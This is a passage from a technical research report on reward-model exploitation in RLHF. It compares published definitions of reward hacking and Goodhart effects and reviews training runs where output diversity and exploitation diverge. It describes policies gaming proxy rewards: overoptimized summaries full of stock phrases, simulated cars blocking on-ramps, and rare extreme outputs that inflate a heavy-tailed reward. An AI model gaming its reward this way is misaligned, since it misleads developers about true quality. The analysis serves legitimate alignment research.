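With Var(V) = 1, Var(X) = 0.5 and β = 0.5, the true reward rises by 2 and the error by 1. The training curve shows a gain of 3, a third of which comes from the error. The true reward still rises at every step, however small β becomes, but at the same KL, a reward without the error would have raised it about 22% more.

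Whether this counts as exploitation is debatable. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, would count it as a regressional Goodhart effect, which arises whenever a proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which summarizes their four types, illustrates this one with drafting basketball players on height alone. *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* calls the effect unavoidable in unconstrained optimization of a fixed metric. But *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this doesn't feel like what the original law was about, and that any natural definition that includes it becomes very broad.

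The objection is persuasive here because every learned reward model has some error of this kind, so every RLHF run would count as exploitation and the word would no longer separate good runs from bad ones. The remedy is also different. *Embedded Agency* recommends using Bayes' rule, which in this example means counting each extra unit of proxy reward as two thirds of a unit of true reward. Training on the corrected score has the same effect as training on the original with β 1.5 times as large, so it leads to the same family of optima. The correction mainly affects how much improvement a developer should report. It seems better to call this overstatement and to keep "exploitation" for cases where the true reward stalls or falls.

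The conclusion also holds for non-normal distributions. If the error X is independent of the true reward V, and X's tail is thin enough for the optimum to exist, then Cov(V, r) = Var(V), which cannot be negative. So when the true reward falls along the family of optima, the error must depend on quality. In the flawed case, for example, the reward model overrates the emoji joke by 1.5 and underrates the better joke by 1.

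If V and X are correlated and jointly normal, the true reward changes at the constant rate Var(V) + Cov(V, X), so it either rises or falls throughout. The familiar curve, in which the true reward rises, peaks and then declines, occurs only if the relation between error and quality changes as the policy moves.

### How published definitions judge the two cases

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a Goodhart effect as using a metric so heavily that further optimization becomes ineffective or harmful. On that description the accurate case has no Goodhart effect, since the proxy misses nothing, and the flawed case has one from β of about 1.13. The type of effect is harder to determine:

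- In the extremal type, optimization pushes the policy outside the range where proxy and goal correlate. This partly fits the flawed case, where a strongly optimized policy gives only responses 1 and 2, which the proxy ranks the wrong way round. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, however, and response 1 already made up a quarter of the reference policy's output.
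- In the causal type, the proxy rewards a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers are longer. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better. Emoji could play the same part if good jokes merely happened to contain them.
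- In the adversarial type, the policy actively manipulates the proxy. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to capture this in its experiments, because its models were too weak.

We can't tell these mechanisms apart from four pairs of numbers. The taxonomy is more useful for explaining exploitation that someone has already found than for detecting it.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a strict mathematical definition. Two reward functions are hackable relative to a set of policies if they rank two policies in the set in opposite orders. The accurate case is unhackable because identical rewards give identical rankings. The flawed case is hackable because the proxy ranks always giving response 1 above always giving response 2, while the true reward ranks them the other way around.

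Almost any error makes a reward hackable in this sense. Suppose the true rewards were 2, 1.1, 0 and 0, and the proxy differed only in giving response 2 a reward of 1. A policy that always gives response 2 has a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1.1. A policy that gives response 1 52% of the time and response 3 otherwise scores 1.04 on both, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher. Yet the proxy ranks the individual responses correctly, and the covariance along the optima is always positive, so training toward the optimum would never exploit it. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all stochastic policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

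"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" calls a proxy reward hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. The paper concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so cannot be safely optimized, but it concedes that the definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to lead to hacking. Whether a reward is hackable also depends on the set of policies being compared. If the set is finite, two rewards can differ meaningfully and still be unhackable. For example, suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of equal value. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable, while one that counts only the attic is hackable. If the set contains only the reward-tilted optima, the definition becomes the covariance test. The average proxy reward always rises as the KL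 penalty weakens, so the two rewards can rank a pair of optima in opposite orders only if the true reward falls somewhere between them.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds two requirements that Skalse and colleagues do not impose. First, the proxy must correlate positively with the true reward on outputs from a base policy, which here is π0. Without this requirement, optimizing the negative of the true reward would count as hacking, although nobody would call the negative a proxy. Second, the policy optimized for the proxy must have a lower true reward than the base policy, so a policy that improves the true reward only slightly is not hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and calls it less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues.

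In the flawed case, the correlation under π0 is 0.41, so r qualifies as a proxy. It is hackable because the policy that maximizes it earns a true reward of 0.5, below the reference policy's 0.63. But a run at β = 0.5 is not yet hacking by this standard, even though the true reward starts falling once β drops below 1.13. Someone with a narrowed policy will usually want both the covariance test, which shows whether to stop optimizing, and Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold, which shows whether the run was worse than not training.

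Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition in several environments. In a traffic simulator where some cars drive themselves, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. The optimized cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic moved fast while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. In the language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one served as the proxy. The base policy scored 16.4 on the large model. Optimizing the proxy without any penalty lowered that score to 9.2, while the best run with a KL penalty reached 16.8. But the large model is only a stand-in for the true reward, and the researchers found that training could hack it too.

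They also prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. If ρ is the correlation under π0, and σ_V and σ_r are the standard deviations of the two rewards there, then

(gain in V)/σ_V ≥ (1/ρ)·[(gain in r)/σ_r − √((1 − ρ²)·χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y)/π0(y) − 1 under the policy itself. In the flawed case, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.10 at β = 1 (the actual gain is 0.13) and correctly guarantees none at β = 0.1. The bound is attractive because it requires true scores only for the reference policy's outputs. However, the chi-squared divergence grows very fast, reaching at least 19 at a KL divergence of 3 nats. With a correlation of 0.41, the bound then guarantees no gain until the proxy reward has risen by 4 standard deviations.

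Another line of work models optimization as keeping only the outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold, then raising the threshold. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining outputs. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation is close to zero, so that further selection is useless, and strong if it is negative, so that selection does harm. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) look mainly at the average of the goal. They call the law weak if this average stays below the goal's maximum, strong if it falls to the minimum, and benign if the goal reaches its maximum even though the correlation vanishes.

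The two versions disagree about the flawed case. If the threshold leaves only responses 1 and 2, the correlation is −1, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call strong. If it leaves only response 1, the true reward is 0.5, which lies between the minimum of 0 and the maximum of 2, so Majka and El-Mhamdi would call the law weak. (Both papers are mainly concerned with limits of continuous distributions, so a set of four responses stretches their definitions somewhat.)

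In the independent normal case, whether the correlation falls depends on how optimization is modeled. A rising threshold keeps only a thin slice of proxy scores, and the correlation goes to zero while the goal increases without limit, which makes this case Majka and El-Mhamdi's standard example of the benign law. The reward-tilted optimum shifts the whole distribution and leaves the variances of V and X unchanged, so the correlation stays the same. A falling correlation among top-scoring outputs is therefore not by itself a sign of exploitation in RLHF.

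| Definition | Accurate case | Flawed case |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance test | No exploitation | Exploitation below β ≈ 1.13 |
| Manheim and Garrabrant | No Goodhart effect | Goodhart effect, type undetermined |
| Skalse and colleagues | Unhackable | Hackable |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Not hackable | Hackable, with hacking below β ≈ 0.43 |
| El-Mhamdi and Hoang | No Goodhart's law | Strong |
| Majka and El-Mhamdi | No Goodhart's law | Weak |

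Every definition in the table needs V. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers therefore cannot locate the breaking point in advance, and the flawed case supports this, since nothing in π0, r or β identifies 1.13 as that point. The paper also argues that strong optimization plausibly leads to the strong form of Goodhart's law by default, because the gap between proxy and intent is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. This second claim seems less secure, because not knowing the form of the error doesn't show that the harmful form is the usual one, though it is a reason to measure the true reward during training.

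### Exploitation by a policy that barely moves

In the flawed case, exploitation eventually narrows the policy and takes it far from π0, but exploitation can also happen without either change. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that under some conditions a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL divergence, while its true reward is no higher than the reference policy's.

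The theorem's key condition is that the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail under π0, meaning the chance of a score above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at). The theorem also requires a finite mean proxy reward, a light-tailed true reward, and a score that depends only on the finished text, as it normally does in RLHF. It does not require the error to be independent of quality.

The proof constructs the policy directly. Pick a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. Those responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average. The divergence this costs is roughly

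(c/t)·log[(c/t)/P0(r > t)]

where P0 is the probability under π0. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the chance of the proxy reward exceeding t under the reference policy is 1/t³, and c is 10. At t = 1,000, the trained policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, it gives one once in 100,000 responses, and the KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats. The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10 in both cases. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of e^(−t), the KL divergence for the same gain would be about 10 nats.

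The policy gains no true reward because it behaves almost exactly like π0. Changing one response in 100,000 could raise average quality noticeably only if the new responses were extraordinarily good, which a light-tailed V rules out. Kwa and colleagues prove that the change in the average of a light-tailed quantity goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

Diversity measures would miss this policy because its entropy is almost unchanged. Someone who sampled 1,000 responses would have about a 1% chance of seeing an extreme one. A log of individual proxy scores would be more informative, since the gain comes from a few enormous values.

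The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. With a truly heavy tail, Z(λ) is infinite at every β, so the objective has no optimum. A real model has finitely many responses up to a given length, so its rewards are bounded and a heavy tail is an approximation. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case quality might improve too. They are more pessimistic about runs that hold the divergence at a fixed target. Once the average proxy reward is large, a policy trained this way can gain more by making its rare extreme responses more extreme, and it loses little proxy reward if its ordinary responses get worse.

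The evidence so far suggests that actual reward models don't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on generated text looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but generated text is closer to what RLHF would produce.

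Sampling rarely reaches the far end of a tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one they found was too improbable under Llama to raise average reward much. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible sequences, and a light-tailed score suggests but does not prove that the error is light-tailed. Rewards tied to outcomes in the world, such as a trading agent's profit, are more likely to have heavy tails.

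Light tails don't make a reward safe. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that the true reward did eventually fall, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that errors depend on quality, though its reward models may instead have had heavier tails. In their simplest example, V is standard normal, and the error has a variance of 4 when V is between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every level of quality, yet strong selection keeps V inside that band, because only there can luck inflate the score. (They give the limiting value of V as 0. By direct calculation it is 1, the top of the band, but either way quality stops improving while the proxy reward keeps rising.)

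### Separating the four causes

Choosing between responses because of noise in the proxy reward is a borderline case under this definition. Suppose that the top two responses in the earlier example, with rewards of 2, 1.9, 0 and 0, are really equally good. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 still removes the second response and raises the average proxy reward by about 0.03. The true reward doesn't change, so a literal reading of the covariance test would count this as exploitation.

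When a policy drops one of several equally good responses, users lose an alternative but no quality, so calling it exploitation would be misleading. Skalse and colleagues propose counting a misranking only if the true rewards differ by more than some ε. Similarly, one can disregard a stall in quality if the total rise in proxy reward is smaller than the reward model's error on the tied responses. If the proxy reward keeps climbing well beyond that error while quality stays flat, the policy is exploiting the reward model.

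The table compares the four causes as optimization gets stronger. Coverage loss can occur even when the reward model scores the lost responses correctly, so the proxy reward need not change. Entropy can rise, fall or stay the same during exploitation. Only the true reward and coverage columns distinguish all the cases that matter to a user, and filling them in requires judging the quality of responses.

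| Cause | Entropy | Proxy reward | True reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted sharpening | Usually falls, but can rise | Rises | Rises | Worse responses disappear |
| Coverage loss | Falls | May not change | Does not fall | Equally good responses disappear |
| Noise-driven choice | Falls | Rises by no more than the reward model's error | Stays flat | Equally good responses disappear, depending on error or chance |
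| Exploitation | Falls, rises or stays the same | Rises, often by much more than that error | Stalls or falls | Better responses may disappear |

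## Training runs in which diversity and exploitation came apart

Published training runs include policies that lost diversity and policies that kept it, both with and without reward exploitation. One convincing run of each kind is enough to show that narrowing and exploitation can each occur without the other, as the formulas in the previous section imply. The runs can't show how often a narrowed policy is exploiting its reward, because researchers chose the models and settings to answer particular questions, and none of the studies counted outcomes in a representative sample of runs. The narrowing rates in the opening section's calculation, 95% for exploiting runs and 80% for the others, therefore remain hypothetical.

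Classifying a run takes some judgment because the studies measure diversity in different ways, and a run can become less diverse by one measure but more diverse by another. Some studies record token entropy, others compare the words in several answers, and others count how many more problems a model solves when it gets extra attempts.

### Overoptimized runs with rising entropy

The clearest case of exploitation without falling entropy comes from Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They removed the KL penalty and paid the policy for entropy instead. The reward for each response was

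r(x, y) − (β/|y|)·log π(y|x)

where |y| is the number of tokens. The second term grows when the policy gives low probability to the tokens it produces. Çağatan and Akgün trained two models from the open Pythia family, with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters, on TL;DR, a dataset of online posts with summaries. GPT-4o-mini then judged how often each model's summary beat the one in the dataset.

The smaller model overoptimized at a learning rate of 10^−6, regardless of the entropy coefficient. At 10^−7, it won about 50–55% of comparisons in the runs where it did not overoptimize, up from 30–35% before reinforcement learning. The larger model overoptimized in every run, even at 5 × 10^−8, and never improved on its starting point. With an ordinary KL penalty, the same model did well at 10^−6 over the same number of steps.

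The entropy term fell and then steadied in the good runs, but rose in the overoptimized ones. An engineer who stopped runs when entropy fell would have stopped the good runs and let the overoptimized ones continue.

Çağatan and Akgün conclude that entropy makes reward hacking worse, which goes further than their evidence. The objective rewarded entropy, so some increase was expected. With the entropy coefficient at 0, the smaller model still won about half of its comparisons at the lower learning rate, so the bonus doesn't explain the good results. At the higher learning rate, the results were bad with every coefficient. The missing KL penalty seems a likelier cause of both the exploitation and the rising entropy. If we ignore the division by length, the optimal policy under an entropy bonus is proportional to exp(r/β), the same as under a KL penalty with a uniform reference policy over all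 token strings. A fluent summarizer has far less entropy than that reference, so it can increase its bonus by drifting toward strange text, on which the reward model has had little training.

They also tried penalizing entropy, which prevented overoptimization in the smaller model at the learning rate where the bonus runs had failed. In the larger model, the penalty either stalled learning or was too weak to stop overoptimization. If rising entropy were the main cause, the penalty should have helped more reliably. KL divergence from the reference policy didn't separate good runs from bad ones either. Under the entropy bonus, the two models ended at almost the same divergence, but only the larger one had overoptimized.

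This case shows that token entropy can rise during exploitation, but not that useful variety can. Garbled text raises the entropy term because its tokens are hard to predict, even though two garbled summaries may have the same content. The win rates also come from greedy decoding, which produces one summary per post, while the entropy term applies to sampled text.

### Narrower answers that are better

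In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) studied what a model stops saying after it is trained for chat. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, its RLHF-trained version, on yes-or-no questions about disputed topics (ConflictingQA) and open-ended questions mostly from online forums (LIMA-OE). They also tested the base model with a few example answers in the prompt and no further training. GPT-4 graded helpfulness. To measure self-similarity, they sampled five answers per question and computed the share of word stems each pair had in common.

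| Questions | Model | Helpfulness (1–5) | Self-similarity | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConflictingQA | Base | 2.21 | 0.17 | 37 |
| ConflictingQA | Base with examples | 4.00 | 0.23 | 203 |
| ConflictingQA | Chat | 4.78 | 0.36 | 412 |
| LIMA-OE | Base | 3.08 | 0.11 | 149 |
| LIMA-OE | Base with examples | 4.34 | 0.24 | 261 |
| LIMA-OE | Chat | 4.94 | 0.34 | 552 |

The chat model's answers were much more alike than the base model's, and GPT-4 rated them much more helpful. To find out what content the chat model's answers had lost, Lake and colleagues compared five base-model answers to each LIMA-OE question with one chat answer. GPT-4 rated how fully the chat answer covered each base answer and, separately, how helpful the base answer was. Base answers with content missing from the chat answer tended to be unhelpful, and the helpful ones mostly contained the same content as the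 chat answer.

Llama 2 Chat had also merged viewpoints. On the disputed questions, the base model usually answered yes or no, and its answers varied between samples. The chat model usually gave both sides, and did so consistently. Classifying each answer as "yes", "no" or "both" would therefore show less variety after training, even though a single answer would usually contain more views.

The prompted base model provides the best evidence that this narrowing doesn't come from exploitation. Adding examples of good answers to the prompt makes the model's answers better and more alike, without changing any weights or using a reward model. Prompting alone accounts for about a third of the rise in self-similarity on ConflictingQA and more than half on LIMA-OE. The rest of the rise could have another cause.

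Llama 2 Chat went through supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Longer answers to the same question also tend to share more words, but length probably doesn't fully explain the similarity, since GPT-3.5 Turbo had the highest self-similarity on ConflictingQA, at 0.45, with answers about a quarter as long as Llama 2 Chat's. A more serious problem is that GPT-4 judged helpfulness, coverage and viewpoint. If it gave long, tidy answers higher scores, much as Llama 2's reward models did, it could have scored reward exploitation as improvement.

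Programs can be checked by running them, without relying on a language model's judgment. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts that specify only the input format, and sampled 32 programs for each. They counted a program as valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input, and two valid programs as different if their outputs differed on at least one input. Their measure, "effective semantic diversity", credits variety only where some of the outputs are valid.

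They compared supervised fine-tuned models with reinforcement-learned models from the same family. Effect sizes here are in standard deviations:

- Validity was higher after reinforcement learning, by 3.2.
- Effective semantic diversity was higher by 2.5.
- Diversity of wording was lower by 1.2, and diversity by embedding similarity was lower by 2.3.

The result for semantic diversity reverses if we count only valid programs, because preference-tuned models produced more duplicates among them. Suppose 10 of a supervised model's 32 programs run and 9 of those are distinct, while 28 of the preference-tuned model's programs run and 16 of those are distinct. The preference-tuned model produces 16 different working programs instead of 9, but the share of working programs that are distinct falls from 90% to 57%. Its sharpening is warranted insofar as it produces fewer broken programs, but it may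 also have lost some coverage.

Effective diversity also rose with reinforcement learning in creative writing, where GPT-4.1 mini was the judge. Diversity of wording rose too, whereas it fell for programs.

Despite the number of samples, the comparison seems to rest on only nine pairs, from three models trained with reinforcement learning, each under three prompt styles. These models may also have gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Running without errors is a low bar for quality, and the pairwise version of the score also counts a working program and a broken one as different, so broken programs earn some credit.

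### Rewarding nothing but confidence

Several groups trained models in 2025 with low entropy as the only goal. The reward does not depend on correctness, so if scores rise, the narrowing itself, or something that comes with it, improved the answers.

Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*, report substantial gains in mathematics, physics and coding without any labeled data. One of their three methods sharpens the next-token probabilities while the model writes its answer, without changing the weights. It also improved scores, so the model must already have been able to produce the better answers without further training. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question Is Already Half the Answer*, minimized entropy over meanings, so that two phrasings of the same answer do not count as variety. The average accuracy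 of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model trained for mathematics, rose from 33.7% to 51.6% on their mathematics benchmarks.

Some of these gains have little to do with confidence. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, ran two useful controls. One rewarded the model only for putting its answer in the required format, and the other gave rewards of 0 or 1 at random. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent correct, were as follows. (GSM8K, MATH500, AMC and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.)

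| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

Random and format rewards give almost identical results, and each produces about a third of the average gain from the low-entropy reward. The other two thirds is harder to dismiss, but most of it comes from benchmarks where the model trained on the test questions, though without seeing the correct answers. On GSM8K, the only benchmark with separate training questions, the low-entropy reward did worse than the format reward for three of the six models, though usually by less than one percentage point.

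In the most extreme result, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025, *One-shot Entropy Minimization*) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a single mathematics problem for ten steps, minimizing the average entropy of its next-token distributions. Its average score on six benchmarks rose from 29.2 to 51.1. The training didn't use correct answers, but choosing the problem did, because they checked which questions the model got right only some of the time. They report peak scores, and changing only the random seed could change the results by a factor of two.

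The gain depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B barely improved, from 23.6% to 24.3%, and a Qwen model that had already had extensive reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%. This fits the covariance rule, under which concentrating on likely answers helps only while more likely answers tend to be better.

### Narrower and worse

With longer training, the same experiment became a case of exploitation. Gao and colleagues averaged their runs over 16 random seeds and found that the mean mathematics score peaked at around step 10, then declined while entropy kept falling. Low entropy is the proxy reward in this experiment and correct answers are the true reward, so after the peak the policy was losing diversity and improving the proxy while the true reward fell.

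This is the clearest example of that combination because independent checks measured quality and the training loss measured narrowing directly. It is also somewhat artificial, since the model was rewarded for narrowness itself. Entropy declines steadily through both the useful and the harmful part of training, and only the benchmark scores show when training became harmful.

*Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) is the classic example with a learned reward model. It reports optimizing summarization policies against the reward model to different degrees. People preferred the new summaries after moderate optimization but liked them less after much stronger optimization, even though the reward model still scored them highly. The published overoptimized samples share odd stock phrases and misspellings, even for posts about different problems. Shypula and colleagues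 cite the paper among several reports that too much optimization against a reward model produces incoherent or undesirable text.

These summaries are good evidence of exploitation because people judged them. The evidence of narrowing is weaker because it comes from reading a few samples. Repeated phrases across unrelated posts also show only that summaries of different posts are similar, not that different summaries of the same post are.

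### More correct answers and fewer solved problems

Most other studies of narrowing report mixed results. An early one, by Kirk and colleagues (2023), found that RLHF generalized better than supervised fine-tuning to unfamiliar inputs but reduced diversity. According to the summary of that study in Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, RLHF reduced diversity both within and across prompts when models summarized text, but made no meaningful difference when they followed general instructions.

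The conflict is easier to measure in models trained with verifiers, because researchers compare pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for large k such as 256. Training often raises pass@1 more than pass@256, and it can lower pass@256. For example, suppose a model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 5%. With 256 attempts, it will almost certainly solve both. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.5%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

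Researchers disagree about what such results show. DeepSeek credited reinforcement learning with discovering new solutions. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Yue and colleagues (2025) and others challenged this view, finding that base models already produce those solutions given enough attempts and that trained models often benefit less from additional attempts. In this view, training mainly makes familiar solutions more likely and loses some of the rare ones.

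Pass@k at large k can also overstate a base model's ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even a model that guessed uniformly at random would get a problem right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Training that removed such guesses would eliminate these successes without reducing any useful ability. This problem doesn't apply to formal proofs, where a program checks every step.

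Kruszewski and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover, a model that writes proofs for the Lean proof assistant, on about 10,000 solvable problems and held out another 200 for testing. Methods that gave high pass@1 tended to give lower pass@256. Pass@1 ranged from roughly 55% to 72% across the methods, while pass@256 ranged from roughly 82% to 88%, a difference of about a dozen theorems in the test set.

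They argue that the standard objective causes this loss because it minimizes the reverse KL from the policy to a target, the starting model conditioned on a correct proof. The reverse KL heavily penalizes a policy for giving answers that the target excludes, but not for leaving out answers that the target includes. The forward KL does the opposite. Their method keeps this target and moves between the two divergences with a setting α. Near α = 1, it behaves like ordinary reinforcement learning and favors pass@1. Low values of α gave the highest pass@256 of all the methods they tested, but somewhat lower pass@1.

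This explanation is plausible for models that can't represent the target exactly, but optimizing the objective exactly would not reduce coverage. By the earlier formula for pass/fail rewards, the optimum at β = 0.5 would raise the two success rates in the example to 88% and 28%, making success more likely on both problems for any number of attempts. A run that makes success rarer on a training problem has therefore missed the optimum. If average accuracy rises and the verifier is sound, the policy hasn't exploited the reward either, so this report classifies the result as coverage loss.

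On-policy self-distillation can also reduce diversity, even with a perfect verifier. In this method, a copy of the model acts as the teacher with a correct solution in its prompt, and the model is trained to match the teacher's token probabilities without that solution in its own prompt. Common solutions appear in the teacher's prompt more often, and each one raises the probability the teacher gives to similar solutions. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) prove in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* that the optimal policy can therefore increase the probability ratio between two equally correct solutions, which the optimum of KL-regularized reinforcement learning would leave unchanged.

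One experiment used Qwen3-1.7B on a path-finding task. Each graph has several chains of named items, such as birds or fruits, and more than one chain leads to the target, so the number of categories a model uses measures the variety of its strategies. Some routes in training were shorter and therefore easier. The self-distilled model did well on its first attempt but gained little from more attempts, and it failed completely on graphs where missing links blocked some of the routes. Extra attempts helped more when the model was trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The difference between the two models did not show up in token entropy.

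The same paper includes a simple example of diversity without exploitation, a simulation with 100 possible actions in which two separate groups of 25 earned the reward. GRPO kept both groups at every KL weight above zero, while self-distillation settled on one. The reward was exact, so GRPO had nothing to exploit. This toy problem doesn't involve a language model, but it shows that a policy can optimize a reward and still keep several strategies. In the path-finding task, Nicolicioiu and colleagues also gave GRPO a bonus for paths that used different categories from the other paths in their group, and the model explored considerably more categories. That result is less clear-cut because the bonus was added to the verifier's score, so a path that missed the target could still earn it.

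Verifier training can also make a model too confident when it is wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on AIME problems. Accuracy improved, and average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Overconfidence, measured as the average amount by which confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The paper's formula for confidence multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response, which would give a value close to zero for a long solution, so the reported figures probably come from a shorter span or an average. The policy has improved for someone who wants one answer, but it may have become less useful for someone who uses agreement between samples to decide when to trust it, since it can repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one.

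### Models that vary too much

All of these studies compare a trained model with another model, but a policy that has narrowed relative to its reference policy may still be more varied than people are. Skobelev and colleagues therefore compare models with human responses. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent responses to the same prompt match. It is 0.05 for twenty equally likely jokes and 1 for a single repeated joke. For code, where exact matches are rare, they use the average structural similarity between two programs instead. Dividing the model's figure by the human figure gives a ratio above 1 if the model is too repetitive and below 1 if it is too varied.

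Skobelev and colleagues tested four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen. On survey questions, three of the four were too repetitive, with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On CodeNet, a collection of human solutions to programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were too repetitive and others too varied. Supervised fine-tuning on human responses moved the ratios toward 1 from either side. The researchers also prove that the gap in collision probability cannot exceed the square root of KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q is the model's. A model close enough to the human distribution therefore has about the right diversity, but the bound is loose. A divergence of 0.01 nats still allows a gap of 0.1, twice the collision probability of the twenty jokes.

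The experiments involve no reinforcement learning, so they don't show that RLHF produces models that vary too much. But they affect how to interpret a fall in diversity after RLHF. The responses of a model with a ratio of 0.74 would have to become about 35% more similar to one another to match the human level. A chart comparing the model's diversity only with the reference policy's would show that whole change as a loss.

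## Finding narrowing that comes from near-tied or noisy rewards

A reward model that should score two coffee jokes equally may accidentally score one 0.2 higher. The optimal policy multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(gap/β), so at β = 0.05 the ratio shifts toward the higher-scored joke by a factor of about 55. An earlier example had the same gap because 55% of people preferred one joke. The optimal policy is the same in both cases, so its confidence can't be used to tell whether the preference is real.

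### How a small error becomes a confident choice

Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under π0, and the error in the gap between their scores is normal with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.2. One response gets more than 90% of their combined probability when the odds exceed 9 to 1, which happens when the scores differ by more than β·log 9, or about 2.2β. The last column of the table extends the example to twenty equally good jokes with independent errors of the same size, spaced as twenty random draws typically are.

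| β | Effect of a 0.2 gap on the ratio | Chance that one of two responses takes over 90% | Share of the highest-scoring of twenty jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | × 1.2 | about 0 | 6% |
| 0.1 | × 7.4 | 27% | 31% |
| 0.05 | × 55 | 58% | 63% |
| 0.02 | × 22,000 | 83% | 96% |

At β = 0.02, about 80% of the time, someone who asks for a joke five times gets the same one every time, even though no joke is better than the rest. Keeping the chance of a 90% split below 3% requires the error in the reward gap to have a standard deviation no larger than β. This is hard to achieve at commonly used values of β.

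### Too few labels

Some of the error comes from chance in the labels. If n annotators compare two equally good jokes, their votes will rarely split evenly, and the fitted Bradley–Terry gap has a standard deviation of about 2/√n. A hundred comparisons of the same pair give the 0.2 in the example, and reducing the error to 0.05 takes 1,600. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) gives three annotators per item as typical of existing datasets. A reward model also learns from similar comparisons on other prompts, so its error on a given pair may be much smaller than three votes would suggest, but we would have to measure the error to know.

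More data helps quickly only when one response is clearly best. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves that the expected loss from picking the wrong top response falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The proof assumes the best response beats every alternative by some fixed margin, which excludes near ties.

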